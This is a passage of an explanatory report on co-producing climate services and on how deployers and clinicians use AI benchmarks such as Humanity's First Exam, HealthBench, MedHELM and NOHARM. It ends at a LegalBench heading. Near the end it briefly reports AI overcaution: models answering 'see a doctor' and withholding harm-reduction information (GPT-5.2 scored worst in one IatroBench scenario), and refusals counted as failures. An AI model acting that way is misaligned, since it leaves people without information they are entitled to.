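Some processes work better than others, and organisers can often tell in advance what will make the difference. *Co-production of climate services* recommends that everyone agree at the start on the intended product and on how much each participant will do, because some users won't have time for the whole process. It gives the example of FRACTAL, which worked with decision-makers in eight southern African cities from 2015 to 2021. The project reportedly improved participants' understanding of urban planning and of what climate information could add to it, but that doesn't show that the cities made better decisions.

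Karcher and colleagues (2025) note that much of the cost of joint work comes from the time and labour of building trust behind the scenes. UNSW (2025), one of the Australian universities involved, adds in a summary of the research that existing relationships can cut this cost dramatically, and that lighter forms of engagement can sometimes achieve similar results. The case study was of marine fisheries, so the savings may be different in climate services. Still, a weather agency that already works with a group of dam managers is probably better placed to define a metric with them than a new project that has no relationship with them.

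### Tailored for whoever pays

A service can fit its user well and still be a poor basis for a public decision. After a damaging flood in 2014, the Norwegian town of Voss invited ideas for preventing another. Hydropower companies proposed tunnels that would carry water away and generate electricity. This was controversial because the river is legally protected.

Two of the companies commissioned a private climate consultancy to make a 3D animation of a future flood. Bremer and colleagues describe the animation as a turning point in the debate. It showed water flowing through the centre of Voss and causing massive damage, then milder floods in three scenarios, the last of which included the companies' own measures. The consultants used official data for a 200-year flood, with extreme rainfall 40% higher by the end of the century under a "business as usual" scenario. Critics complained that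 the animation hid the uncertainty in these figures and favoured the companies. One resident asked whether the projection allowed for extra vegetation upstream, which might reduce flooding in a warmer, wetter climate. The national water authority admitted that it didn't but defended the scenario.

The animation was clear, local and made for a specific decision, so it met many of the usual standards for a good climate service. But the companies that paid for it had a stake in the outcome, and the residents had no say in which flood it showed.

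Private tailoring of this kind is common. Larosa and colleagues report that public institutions in the European Union dominate the production of basic climate data, while private firms mostly turn it into products for particular users. They worry that commercial incentives could favour detailed risk tools for banks and insurers over services for vulnerable communities with little money. Their paper is from November 2026, but its description of the sector as "supply push" is based on two works from 2019, so that description is better evidence of what specialists currently believe than of how the sector has changed since 2019.

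For their own contribution, the four authors rated 72 risks and opportunities that AI brings to public climate services, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The items covered data, models and infrastructure, and six kinds of factor, from political to environmental. One of the highest-rated risks, at 3.25, was the dependence of user-facing services on AI models owned by private companies.

The authors gave identical scores on only four of the 72 items, and their scores differed by at least two points on 42. Only about a quarter of the variation in a single assessor's scores reflected real differences between the items. Averaging the four assessors' scores raised this to 58%, which the authors call moderately reliable. But another measure of agreement was 0.25, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The results are useful as a list of concerns, but they can't support fine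 comparisons, such as the finding that risks are slightly greater in user-facing services (2.33) than in basic data production (2.17).

There is firmer evidence that AI forecasts could leave some users further behind. *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information* (Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a seven-day temperature forecast in rich countries is more accurate than a one-day forecast in poor ones. Other researchers found that the European Centre's AI model was more accurate overall than its physics-based one, but that the gains were larger in wealthier and more densely populated regions. One likely cause is that developers usually train these models to reduce average error, so places with plenty of observations count for most. Mozaffari and colleagues want users to become partners in producing climate knowledge. That could help decide which errors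 matter, though poorer countries would also need more weather stations and computing power.

Larosa and colleagues raise a newer concern, that relying on AI-generated advice can create a "false perception of co-production". Suppose a farmer asks a chatbot when to plant and gets an answer that mentions the right crop, village and soil. The answer feels personal, but the farmer had no part in deciding how to define the start of the rains or how many false alarms were acceptable. The answer may also rest on a forecast that nobody has checked for that village. Larosa and colleagues acknowledge that researchers haven't yet assessed how much such tools influence climate service users' decisions.

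## What do deployers get from AI benchmarks?

Deployers mostly use AI benchmarks to decide which models to try. Two interview studies, each with 19 participants, suggest that few deployers trust a score enough to use it to decide whether to deploy a model.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed people in the United States who had used benchmarks in their jobs or had decided against using them. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. For researchers, beating the previous best score was often enough, and one said that a paper that doesn't do so won't get published. People in product and policy roles also needed to know whether a model was good enough for the job. One engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but not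 for comparing two people's health.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that a low score can stop a deployment but a high score doesn't guarantee one. The evidence that low scores stop deployments is mixed. A research engineer called a very bad result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, and another participant described colleagues working late to fix a model whose scores had dropped just before release. But a software developer had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark. Low scores clearly lead the people building a model to do more work on it, but it's less clear how often they change an outside buyer's mind.

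The second study, *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), covers people who build products on other companies' language models, such as a tool that writes up clinical conversations and another that analyses legal documents. These teams are partly developers and partly deployers, since they choose a model they can't retrain and then offer the product to others. Several used public leaderboards to narrow down their choice of model. None ran a large benchmark suite on the finished product, and one participant called such tests "bordering on useless". Instead, 17 collected feedback from users and 15 worked with experts in the product's field. Twelve began with "vibe checks", trying the system informally and judging whether the answers felt right.

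Both studies recruited partly through professional networks and relied on what people said they did, so they can't show how common these habits are. The samples also included almost no hospital managers or law firm partners choosing a finished product. The interviews took place in September 2024 and early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then, but better models don't fix the main complaint, which was that benchmarks test the wrong things.

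### One number to publish

Benchmarks began as a tool for buyers. According to Hardy and colleagues, the first ones tested computer hardware, and government agencies needed a standard test to compare vendors fairly. In the 1980s the US defence research agency DARPA paid for a common test of speech recognition. With it, researchers could make a change, check the score and try again instead of waiting for infrequent evaluations.

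Developers still want a single number from a benchmark, because it shows quickly whether the new version beats the old one. If the new version also beats the competition, the company can advertise it. A study participant who built safety tests at a company rarely reported just one number, because improving one quality often made another worse. This "drives a lot of the developers nuts", the participant said, because they want a single number to optimise. The danger is that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target, which is known as Goodhart's law. Another participant, a venture capitalist, said public benchmarking "has become like propaganda".

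Deployers have to deal with a model's mistakes, so they need to know how it fails in their particular setting and whether it does the work better than people do now. One participant gave the example of a legal benchmark on which every model scores between 70% and 80%. The models are doing very well if human lawyers score 60%, but none of them is ready if the work requires 99%. A law firm can't tell which is true from the scores alone.

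Still, the needs of developers and deployers sometimes overlap. One product team in the study by van der Maden and colleagues chose to report an F1 score, which combines two kinds of accuracy into one figure, because coworkers could follow it without knowing how it was calculated. Anyone who needs a manager's approval has some reason to want a single number. General benchmarks can also suit deployers when they measure something close to the job the system has to do. Some of the most satisfied participants in Hardy and colleagues' study worked on speech recognition, where the usual score is the proportion of words the system gets wrong.

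### Right once or right every time

The main score on most benchmarks is the chance that a model answers a question correctly on a single try. A deployer may ask similar questions thousands of times, so consistency matters too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured both with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

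The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family tests the same ability with different details, such as new names or a different picture. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would answer a question correctly on all four of four attempts, and how often it would do so for all four questions in a family, which takes 16 correct answers.

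| Model | Right on a single try | Same question right 4 times out of 4 | Whole family right, 16 out of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

The top five models are right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they get a whole family right only 86% of the time on average. One mistake in 16 is enough to fail a family, so this doesn't mean that they answer 14% of questions wrongly. The stricter score mainly magnifies small differences between models. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind on whole families.

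It also matters whether a model repeats the same mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra is right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were random, it would answer a question correctly 16 times in a row only about 70% of the time. It actually did so 92.4% of the time, because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes. A deployer can find the first kind of error by testing and keep those cases away from the model. A short trial can easily miss the second kind, though asking the same question several times may expose it.

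A deployer also can't assume that a model that passes one version of a question will pass another. Among the 12 best models, most families with any failures had them on only one of the four questions. A hospital that tests a few typical questions could therefore miss the wording that causes a failure.

Several other details of the exam affect what a deployer can learn from it:

- The table shows each model at the highest reasoning effort tested. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol lost 18 to 20 points on whole families, while Gemini 4 Neon hardly changed. A deployer who chooses a cheaper setting may get a much less reliable system.
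- Errors in reading images made up 73% of wrong answers. A law firm that works only with text could give these less weight.
- A refusal counts as a failure, which cost Claude Opus 5.5 4.4 points. That is reasonable for harmless questions like these, but a hospital might prefer a refusal, which sends the case to a nurse, to a wrong answer that nobody notices.

Kelly and colleagues chose questions that had made at least one earlier model fail, so the results don't show how often models fail in ordinary work. As a rough baseline, they also had four people answer the first question in each family. The people were right 90.8% of the time, less often than any of the top five models on a single try. All four were right on only 86 of the 136 questions, or 63%, even though the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of the four could answer. Four people answering once isn't the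 same as one model answering four times, but a deployer who expects perfect consistency from a model should first check how consistent its staff are.

### Results without a plan

The results of testing a product in its own setting can be hard to act on. In the study by van der Maden and colleagues, 17 of the 19 participants had trouble turning their results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the "results-actionability gap".

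Some feedback was too general to act on. A young Black woman who tried one team's chatbot found it patronising. The team hadn't noticed this and took it seriously, but they couldn't tell from her comment whether to change the chatbot's instructions, the length of its answers or the whole conversation. Precise scores could be just as hard to use. A bad result might come from the model, its instructions, its settings or the software that finds documents for it, and one participant described having to build separate tests to find out which.

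One team measured "groundedness", or whether the customer's documents supported the answers. They chose it partly because their colleagues rejected it less than the other options. When a participant asked what the team would do about a score of 0.5, the developers had no plan beyond watching for trends. Nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Groundedness is sensible to measure, but it wasn't decision-relevant for this team because no score would have changed what they did.

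As a remedy, van der Maden and colleagues suggest deciding in advance how each part is most likely to fail, how the team will notice, and what it can change. One participant listed the outcomes the team wanted to prevent, turned them into requirements and matched every test to a requirement, so the team could tell from a failed test what needed fixing. The researchers also advise changing one thing at a time. The advice is sensible and comes from teams that said it had worked for them, but the study didn't test it.

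The researchers also argue that teams need vibe checks because AI systems are unpredictable, and that researchers should help teams do them more systematically. They may be right, since people can notice a patronising tone that no existing score measures. But the study didn't compare products from teams that relied on vibe checks with products from other teams, so it can't show how many serious failures these checks miss.

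### Defining a quality before measuring it

Teams also struggle to agree on what words such as "groundedness" and "relevance" mean. The definition is often hidden in the scoring software or the instructions to graders, where a nurse or lawyer is unlikely to find it. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose defining a concept separately from building its measure, so that people without technical training can help define it.

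Their main example is text that demeans social groups. In the first step, the participants choose which groups to consider and agree on observable signs, such as comparing a group to animals or a disease. They also decide how to combine the signs, for example by adding up how often each occurs. Someone who has never built a classifier can point out that the list of signs leaves out common slurs. In the second step, specialists work out how to detect the signs, perhaps by training human graders or writing software.

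This resembles the hierarchy that Project Hyperion's managers and scientists used to get from "flooding" to a formula. Hyperion's managers stayed involved until the group had a formula, but the users of an AI system could leave after the first step. Leaving then would save them time, though some of the later choices also matter. For example, linguists and members of the groups concerned may disagree about which sentences are demeaning, so the choice of graders can change the score.

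Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, tried out the first step in six New York workshops with 23 members of the public. The workshops discussed "erasure", which covers speech that disempowers a social group by ignoring its differences from others or denying that it exists. Participants mostly agreed with a definition researchers had already written, but they found a gap in it. When they discussed a system that kept writing love stories about heterosexual couples, one participant said it would be erasure if the system still did so after 100 requests, a pattern that a test grading one story at a time would miss.

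That correction is useful, and the people who made it didn't need to know how the eventual test would work. But they were revising a concept that researchers had chosen, not deciding whether to deploy anything. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't build a measure, so it isn't known whether the revised definition would produce a better one.

People may not be able to settle a definition before they see what a system produces, either. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners develop automatic checks for a language model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets and described them. As the practitioners graded the answers, they added new criteria and changed what the existing ones meant, which the researchers called "criteria drift". One participant who started by grading some answers discovered rules that weren't in the model's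 instructions. Another, who had started with the criteria, thought the tool should have made everyone look at 20 examples first.

The study was small, and its model, GPT-3.5, is now old. But the difficulty probably doesn't depend on the model, because Hyperion's managers and scientists had similar trouble with "peak streamflow". Wallach and colleagues allow for this difficulty by expecting evaluators to revise their definitions.

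Revising the criteria makes scores harder to compare, though. If graders become stricter, the next model may look worse than the last one even if it is better. People may also get used to a model's habits and relax the criteria it fails. Evaluators can limit both problems by revising the criteria on one set of answers, then scoring every model on a fresh set without changing the criteria again.

### What general benchmarks do better

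A shared benchmark gives deployers scores they can compare. As an academic told Hardy and colleagues, "the whole community knows you measure the same thing". If 20 hospitals each write their own test, nobody can tell whether a tool scored higher at one of them because it worked better there or because the test was easier. A shared benchmark also costs the deployer little, because someone else has written the questions and often run the models. The product teams that van der Maden and colleagues interviewed found experts expensive to recruit and often had to create their test data from scratch.

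Outsiders can also inspect a public benchmark. One participant in Hardy and colleagues' study had read the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, and called them "awful" because many were irrelevant or wrong. Another participant, who built tests for particular industries, kept the data secret so that developers couldn't train their models on it, but that also prevented customers from checking the questions. Kelly and colleagues compromised by publishing 112 of their questions and keeping the other 432 private.

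Shared benchmarks can also use larger samples. If a hospital tests a tool on 100 emergencies, a tool that misses 3% of emergencies would still catch all 100 about one time in 20. To be equally confident that a tool misses fewer than 1%, the hospital would need about 300 emergencies without a miss. Few hospitals could collect and check that many cases for every tool they consider, but a shared benchmark could draw on many sites.

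Even a large benchmark may not separate the best models. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, the models in second, third and fourth place scored 86.9%, 85.8% and 83.4% on whole families, each with a margin of error of more than five points. A larger sample makes the scores more precise but doesn't change what the benchmark measures.

It therefore makes sense to shortlist models using general benchmarks and then test those models on the job itself, as many of the interviewed teams already do. This works less well for an organisation that can't afford its own tests, or for harms too rare to appear in them.

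### Two attempts to have both

In one attempt to make tests both relevant and comparable, Holmes and colleagues propose context specification, a procedure for turning a deployer's concerns into constructs. Its main product is a document called a Context Brief. In the rail company example, the brief lists what is still unknown, including how often recruiters overrule the AI's ranking of applicants and whether the company records it when they do. An evaluator could then measure this.

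The brief is specific to one company, but other companies can use the same constructs. If several companies define over-reliance in the same way, for example, they can compare their results even if they use different tools. Holmes and colleagues hope researchers will build shared libraries of such constructs and scoring rules.

To follow the procedure, an organisation needs accurate records of how the work is done and people who know how to learn from staff what isn't written down. Holmes and colleagues suggest using language models to read the documents and propose topics, but accept that finding out about informal workarounds and time pressure usually requires talking to staff. They haven't yet shown that any of this leads to a better evaluation. The rail company is hypothetical, and they leave real deployments to future work.

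The other attempt is the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), based at Virginia State University. *Real-World AI Evaluation*, a white paper by Schwartz and Waters (2026), describes its plans. Schwartz also co-wrote the context specification paper, which was part of FRAME's work.

FRAME plans to have thousands of people use commercial AI systems remotely for realistic tasks and report what happened, including when they corrected an answer or gave up on the tool. A script would run the same tasks without them, and comparing the two sets of results would show how much the outcome depends on the people. A transport company could use this to find out which parts of planning routes and notifying customers still need a dispatcher. If organisations used the same tasks, their results would be comparable, and panels of nurses or civil servants would make the results more relevant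 to those jobs. FRAME would regularly publish indicators such as how much rework a tool creates and whether some groups have to work harder to get the same result.

This test is more realistic than an exam, but it is still a simulation. A nurse doing an online exercise has no patients waiting and no colleague to ask, and may check the AI's answers more or less carefully than on a ward. The trials' sponsors can also choose the questions, although Schwartz and Waters say the university's policies govern the methods and the decision to publish. Those policies protect the results better than they protect the choice of what to study, which was the weak point of the flood animation in Voss.

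FRAME is still a plan. The white paper reports no trial results and does not specify formulas for FRAME's indicators. A good first trial would use a tool that several organisations have already deployed, so that researchers could check whether the problems FRAME's panels report match those staff have at work.

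## What do AI tests designed with clinicians measure?

In the best-known medical AI tests, clinicians have helped decide what counts as a good answer, but not what score a system needs before a hospital should use it. Some tests involve them even less. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, a review of 39 benchmarks, lists one in which experts only screened cases taken from medical journals. Clinicians can also write the cases, write the grading criteria, or define the range of tasks a test should cover. Their largest role would be to define the hospital's decision by specifying what the AI would do in the clinic, what it would replace, and which results would lead the hospital to reject it.

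### How HealthBench works

Physicians wrote the grading criteria for HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations. The user in each may be a patient or a clinician, and the model writes the next reply. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, OpenAI selected the conversations for difficulty, and some are synthetic while others come from people trying to make models fail.

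The 262 physicians had practised in 60 countries. As National Law Review's *HealthBench* describes their work, they helped define the criteria, wrote the rubrics and checked the automatic grading. A reply gets its score in three steps:

1. For each conversation, there is a list of criteria, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". Each is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a good reply should avoid. There are 48,562 criteria in all.
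2. A language model, GPT-4.1, decides whether the reply meets each criterion. There is no partial credit.
3. The score is the reply's total points divided by the most it could have earned. The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, with a negative average counted as zero.

Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, which at least two physicians validated, apply to many. Scores depend heavily on which criteria and conversations are used. When OpenAI tested seven of its models, they scored 32% to 60% on the whole benchmark, 83% to 93% on the consensus criteria, and 0% to 32% on a set of especially hard conversations. A hospital therefore needs to know which version of HealthBench a score comes from to interpret it.

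### A dangerous omission with a good score

A rubric score can hide a serious mistake. In an invented example, someone writes that they have a sudden headache, the worst of their life, and asks which painkiller to take. Such a headache can mean bleeding around the brain, so the person should go to hospital immediately.

| Criterion (invented) | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to go to hospital now | 10 | No | Yes |
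| Asks about fever, a stiff neck and weakness | 7 | Yes | No |
| Gives correct doses for common painkillers | 6 | Yes | No |
| Explains common causes of headaches | 6 | Yes | No |
| Uses plain language | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests ways to prevent headaches | 4 | Yes | No |
| Total | 38 | 28 (74%) | 15 (39%) |

Answer A gets nearly twice the score of Answer B, although it could lead to the person's death. A further penalty of 10 points for not mentioning the hospital would lower A's score only to 47%, still higher than B's. Without a penalty, B would win only if the first criterion were worth more than 23 points, and HealthBench allows at most 10. A physician who noticed the problem could avoid it by leaving the minor merits out of the rubric.

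A rubric's points reflect how bad each error is, as the weights in net benefit do. But *GAPS* (2025) argues that HealthBench's physicians gave no clear rationale for ranking one criterion above another, and it proposes generating rubrics from clinical guidelines instead.

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ClinConsensus*, tried to fix the problem with a threshold. Their benchmark has 2,500 Chinese cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria, and an answer gets no credit until it meets ten of them. Eleven models met 40% to 52% of the criteria on average but scored 18% to 33% with the threshold. Most of that drop comes from the formula, since an answer that meets 15 of the 30 criteria scores 50% on the simple average and 29% with the threshold. The threshold also wouldn't help in the headache example, because all the criteria count equally and Answer A meets more of them. Zheng and colleagues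 acknowledge that their score doesn't reflect how serious an error is, and leave penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

PhysicianBench, which tests AI agents on tasks in a simulated health-record system, has a much stricter rule. An agent passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint (*InclusionMed*, 2026). There are 670 checkpoints in 100 cases, so an agent that passes 95% of them, with failures scattered at random, would pass only about 70% of cases. Both headache answers would fail under this rule. The rule protects against dangerous omissions, but it treats a badly written note as harshly as a wrong prescription. A hospital might do better to fail an answer outright only for errors on a short list, and to score everything else.

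Neither rule catches an error that nobody thought of when writing the rubric. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted known errors into answers to 500 HealthBench questions and found that the rubrics could miss clinically important ones. More targeted criteria caught some of these, but they also flagged the original answers, so it is hard to tell how much the grading improved. Because the errors were inserted, the study also can't show how often models make such mistakes themselves.

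### How far do physicians agree?

OpenAI checked its automatic grader against physicians. In the data it released, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether replies met the consensus criteria. The grader's macro F1, which gives equal weight to how well it identifies met and unmet criteria, was 0.709. The physicians marked 77% as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them that often, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.44.

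As a grader, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, which was between 55% and 75% by OpenAI's measure. But the comparison covered only the 34 consensus criteria, so it doesn't directly show how well GPT-4.1 applies the tens of thousands of others.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed the same judgements and found that physicians were split on 22.5% of cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one reply. Two people who each marked a random 77% of criteria as met would disagree about 35% of the time, so the physicians agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin. They were split on 25.8% of cases involving emergency referrals, which a hospital would care about more than most things.

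Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient graders wouldn't reduce disagreement much, because differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their judgements, while 82% was specific to the case. Missing details or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Test designers could reduce some of the disagreement by giving more information about the patient, although missing details and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of it.

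Some disagreement should probably remain, because OpenAI listed differences in risk tolerance among its causes. A majority vote on the grade would hide these.

### Opinions, guidelines or outcomes?

Physicians' criteria also reflect assumptions about where patients live. *Filling in the Clinical Gaps in Benchmark* (2025) found that HealthBench's topics apply to Japan much better than its criteria do, because the standards for a good answer depend on local practice. *Beyond the Rubric* (2025) describes a similar problem in evaluating Myna Bolo, an Indian chatbot for sexual and reproductive health. The rubrics were based on laws, diets and ways of paying for care that differ from India's, so answers that were correct locally could lose points.

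Patients' views were missing too. Myna Bolo's users, many with limited literacy, preferred brief next steps and warning signs to detailed guidance, especially when a question was urgent. A longer answer might score higher but help them less. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher et al., 2026) found a comparable difference in nutrition and maths teaching. Language models wrote mostly procedural checks tied to the immediate task. Experts wrote criteria about facts and preventing misconceptions, while lay people cared more about whether they could use the answer. A panel of physicians is therefore likely to leave out some of what patients need, even if its members have worked in many countries.

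Basing the criteria on guidelines, as GAPS recommends, would make them easier to justify. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, object that guidelines are also human summaries and can hide uncertainty and differences between patients. They want evaluations to use records of what happened to patients after treatment. Those outcomes are closer to what a hospital cares about, but the records need careful handling because doctors give sicker patients different treatments.

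### When models outscore doctors

OpenAI's successor to the benchmark, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases in which the model replies to a clinician. OpenAI chose them from 15,079 candidates and deliberately included about 3.5 times the usual share of cases that its recent models found hard. In about a third of the cases, physicians were trying to make a model fail. For comparison, specialists answered the same questions with web access and unlimited time, as Wizwand, a site that tracks benchmark results, reports. These are some of the scores on its leaderboard in May 2026, from *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*:

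| | Score |
|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| MDIA v1.0.53 | 62.7 |

Doctors may leave out things they consider obvious or unnecessary, and a rubric counts each omission as a failure. The specialists' score of 43.7 therefore doesn't mean that they were wrong more than half the time. Physicians' answers to 285 cases in ClinConsensus also scored low, meeting only about ten of the 30 criteria on average when other physicians graded them. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, but a model can still gain by being more thorough than a busy doctor would be.

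Thoroughness probably isn't the whole explanation. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians directly compared replies from models and from other physicians, over 3,500 reviewed responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant higher on every quality it considered and found that the model missed fewer warning signs than the physicians who wrote replies. This is good evidence that the model writes better replies, but a hospital also needs to know what patients and staff do after reading them.

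The same rubrics can guide a model's development. OpenAI uses physicians' feedback both to test and to improve ChatGPT, and *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) describes other researchers who use rubric scores directly as a training signal. This can improve models, but Goodhart's law is a risk here too.

OpenAI also monitors real conversations, and found that the share of health replies with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. This is useful because real conversations include the ordinary questions that a benchmark of hard cases leaves out. But a hospital can't work out what share of replies still have flagged problems without knowing the original rate.

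### MedHELM starts from the work

For Stanford's MedHELM, researchers instead drew up a list of tasks that people in health care might give a language model, from suggesting diagnoses to scheduling staff, and asked 29 clinicians to check it in a survey that took about half an hour. The clinicians assigned 96.7% of the subcategories to the categories the researchers had intended, and rated the list's coverage 4.21 out of 5. Their 107 comments helped the researchers expand the list from 98 tasks to 121.

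The high match shows that the categories make sense to clinicians, but not which tasks a hospital most needs help with. Stanford HAI's *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical applications* reports that the clinicians came from Stanford Health Care and a Stanford programme in clinical informatics. They may therefore have been unusually comfortable with technology.

The researchers then assembled 37 benchmarks, 13 of them new, to cover every subcategory. Twelve of the new ones use electronic health records, which contain ambiguities and shorthand that exam questions lack. This is an advantage, since an earlier review had found that only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient records. But 37 benchmarks are too few to test each of the 121 tasks separately, and 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark.

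*Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* reports results for nine models, all now well behind the best. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini did best, each winning 66% of its comparisons with other models. Average scores varied by type of work:

| Type of work | Range of model averages |
|---|---|
| Communicating with patients | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
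| Helping with medical research | 0.65–0.75 |
| Supporting clinical decisions | 0.63–0.77 |
| Administration | 0.53–0.63 |

Some of the gap between the note-writing and administrative scores may come from stricter marking. A jury of three language models rated the notes for accuracy, completeness and clarity, while the administrative tests required exact answers or matching billing codes. A hospital could therefore be mistaken if it concluded from these scores that AI is safer for writing notes than for paperwork.

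The jury's agreement with clinicians was 0.47 on a scale where 1 is perfect, slightly above the 0.43 between clinicians themselves. But an automatic measure of how closely an answer resembles a reference text scored nearly as high, at 0.44, and the check covered only 56 answers.

The most useful result for a buyer may be that general rankings didn't carry over to medical work. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on general tests to the 44th on MedHELM. A hospital can also add a benchmark based on its own records. MedHELM doesn't yet test systematically for harmful recommendations, or for whether a model defers to a person when it is unsure.

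### Scoring harm

Tests that score harm come closer to a hospital's concerns. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, started with 100 cases based on questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. They used language models to generate a wide range of good and bad actions for each case, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, and condensed these to 4,249. Three physicians then rated each action from 1 to 9:

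- A rating of 7 to 9 means that a doctor should take the action and that leaving it out could cause harm.
- A rating of 4 to 6 means that the action is uncertain, so it counts as neither harmful nor necessary.
- A rating of 1 to 3 means that taking the action could cause harm.

Ratings at either end of the scale indicate severe harm. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe. The physicians' ratings were within two points of one another for 95.5% of the clearly appropriate or inappropriate actions. This test of agreement is looser than HealthBench's, so the two figures aren't comparable.

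In tests run mainly in May and June 2026, 20 general models and four clinical search tools made errors with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which checking only for bad advice would have missed.

These percentages assume that a doctor follows the AI's plan exactly and adds nothing. The automatic grader also tended to count an action as missing when the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions involved counselling or follow-up. The rates could therefore overstate the danger when a careful doctor uses the tool, although a hurried one might well follow an incomplete plan.

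Wu and colleagues also scored a plan to do nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. All the models did better, but few hospitals would be choosing between an AI tool and no care. Their randomised study of 101 generalist physicians provides a more realistic baseline. Each physician wrote plans for two cases with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but the physicians left out many of GPT-5.4's good suggestions and still scored below many AI systems working alone. A hospital that relied on the model's own score would therefore overestimate the quality of the plans its staff would write with it. The study assessed only written plans, so trials with patients are needed to show whether using AI improves their health.

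The clinical search tools outperformed the general models in NOHARM. But the Jerusalem Post's *A surprise in the AI world* reports on a *Nature Medicine* study in which general models such as Claude and Gemini did better than dedicated medical tools. Without a test that resembles the intended use, a buyer can't safely assume that a product built for medicine is better or worse than a general model.

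Harm scores can also expose excessive caution. A model that answers every question with "see a doctor" avoids dangerous advice but may leave someone without information they need. *IatroBench* (2026) scores such omissions from 0 to 4, with 4 being the worst. In one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky activity safer), GPT-5.2 received a 4, while four of the other five models received a 1. HealthBench covers part of this problem, with 482 conversations about emergency referrals and 594 about when to ask for more information.

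Researchers can collect only as many harm ratings as physicians have time to give. *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) proposes using a jury of language models to rate harm on seven dimensions. NOHARM also uses an automatic grader, but only to match a model's advice to actions that physicians have already rated. If models also rate the harm, the hospital has to trust them on which errors matter.

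### From a harm score to a hospital's decision

Suppose a clinic wants an AI tool to read patients' messages and refer urgent cases to hospital, and in a test the tool catches every emergency but also refers 5% of the other patients. If 50 of the clinic's 10,000 monthly messages are emergencies, the tool would make about 500 needless referrals, or ten for each emergency. In a service where 1,000 of the 10,000 messages are emergencies, it would make 450 needless referrals, or fewer than one for every two emergencies.

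Even with identical test results, a clinic that accepts up to nine needless referrals per emergency should reject the tool, while the other service should accept it. HealthBench and NOHARM can't show which decision is right for a particular clinic, because their designers chose cases for difficulty, range or clinical interest, not to match that clinic's patients. Clinicians at each site could use their own records to work out how common emergencies are among their patients.

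Staffing could change the answer again. Five hundred needless referrals a month is about 17 a day, and if the local emergency department can't handle them, people with real emergencies may wait longer. A nurse could check each alert first, but the clinic would then have to test the nurse and the tool together. If messages currently wait until Monday, even a tool with many false alarms could be worth having.

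## What do AI tests designed with lawyers and journalists measure?

Lawyers have had more say than clinicians in what some AI tests cover. For the Vals Legal AI Report, which compares legal AI products, law firms chose the tasks and wrote the questions and answers. The scores measure how closely a product's work matches what those firms expect, but not whether the firms' clients get better advice. Journalists who tried to design a test for newsrooms couldn't agree on whether their industry should have a common benchmark.

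### LegalBench and the work it left out

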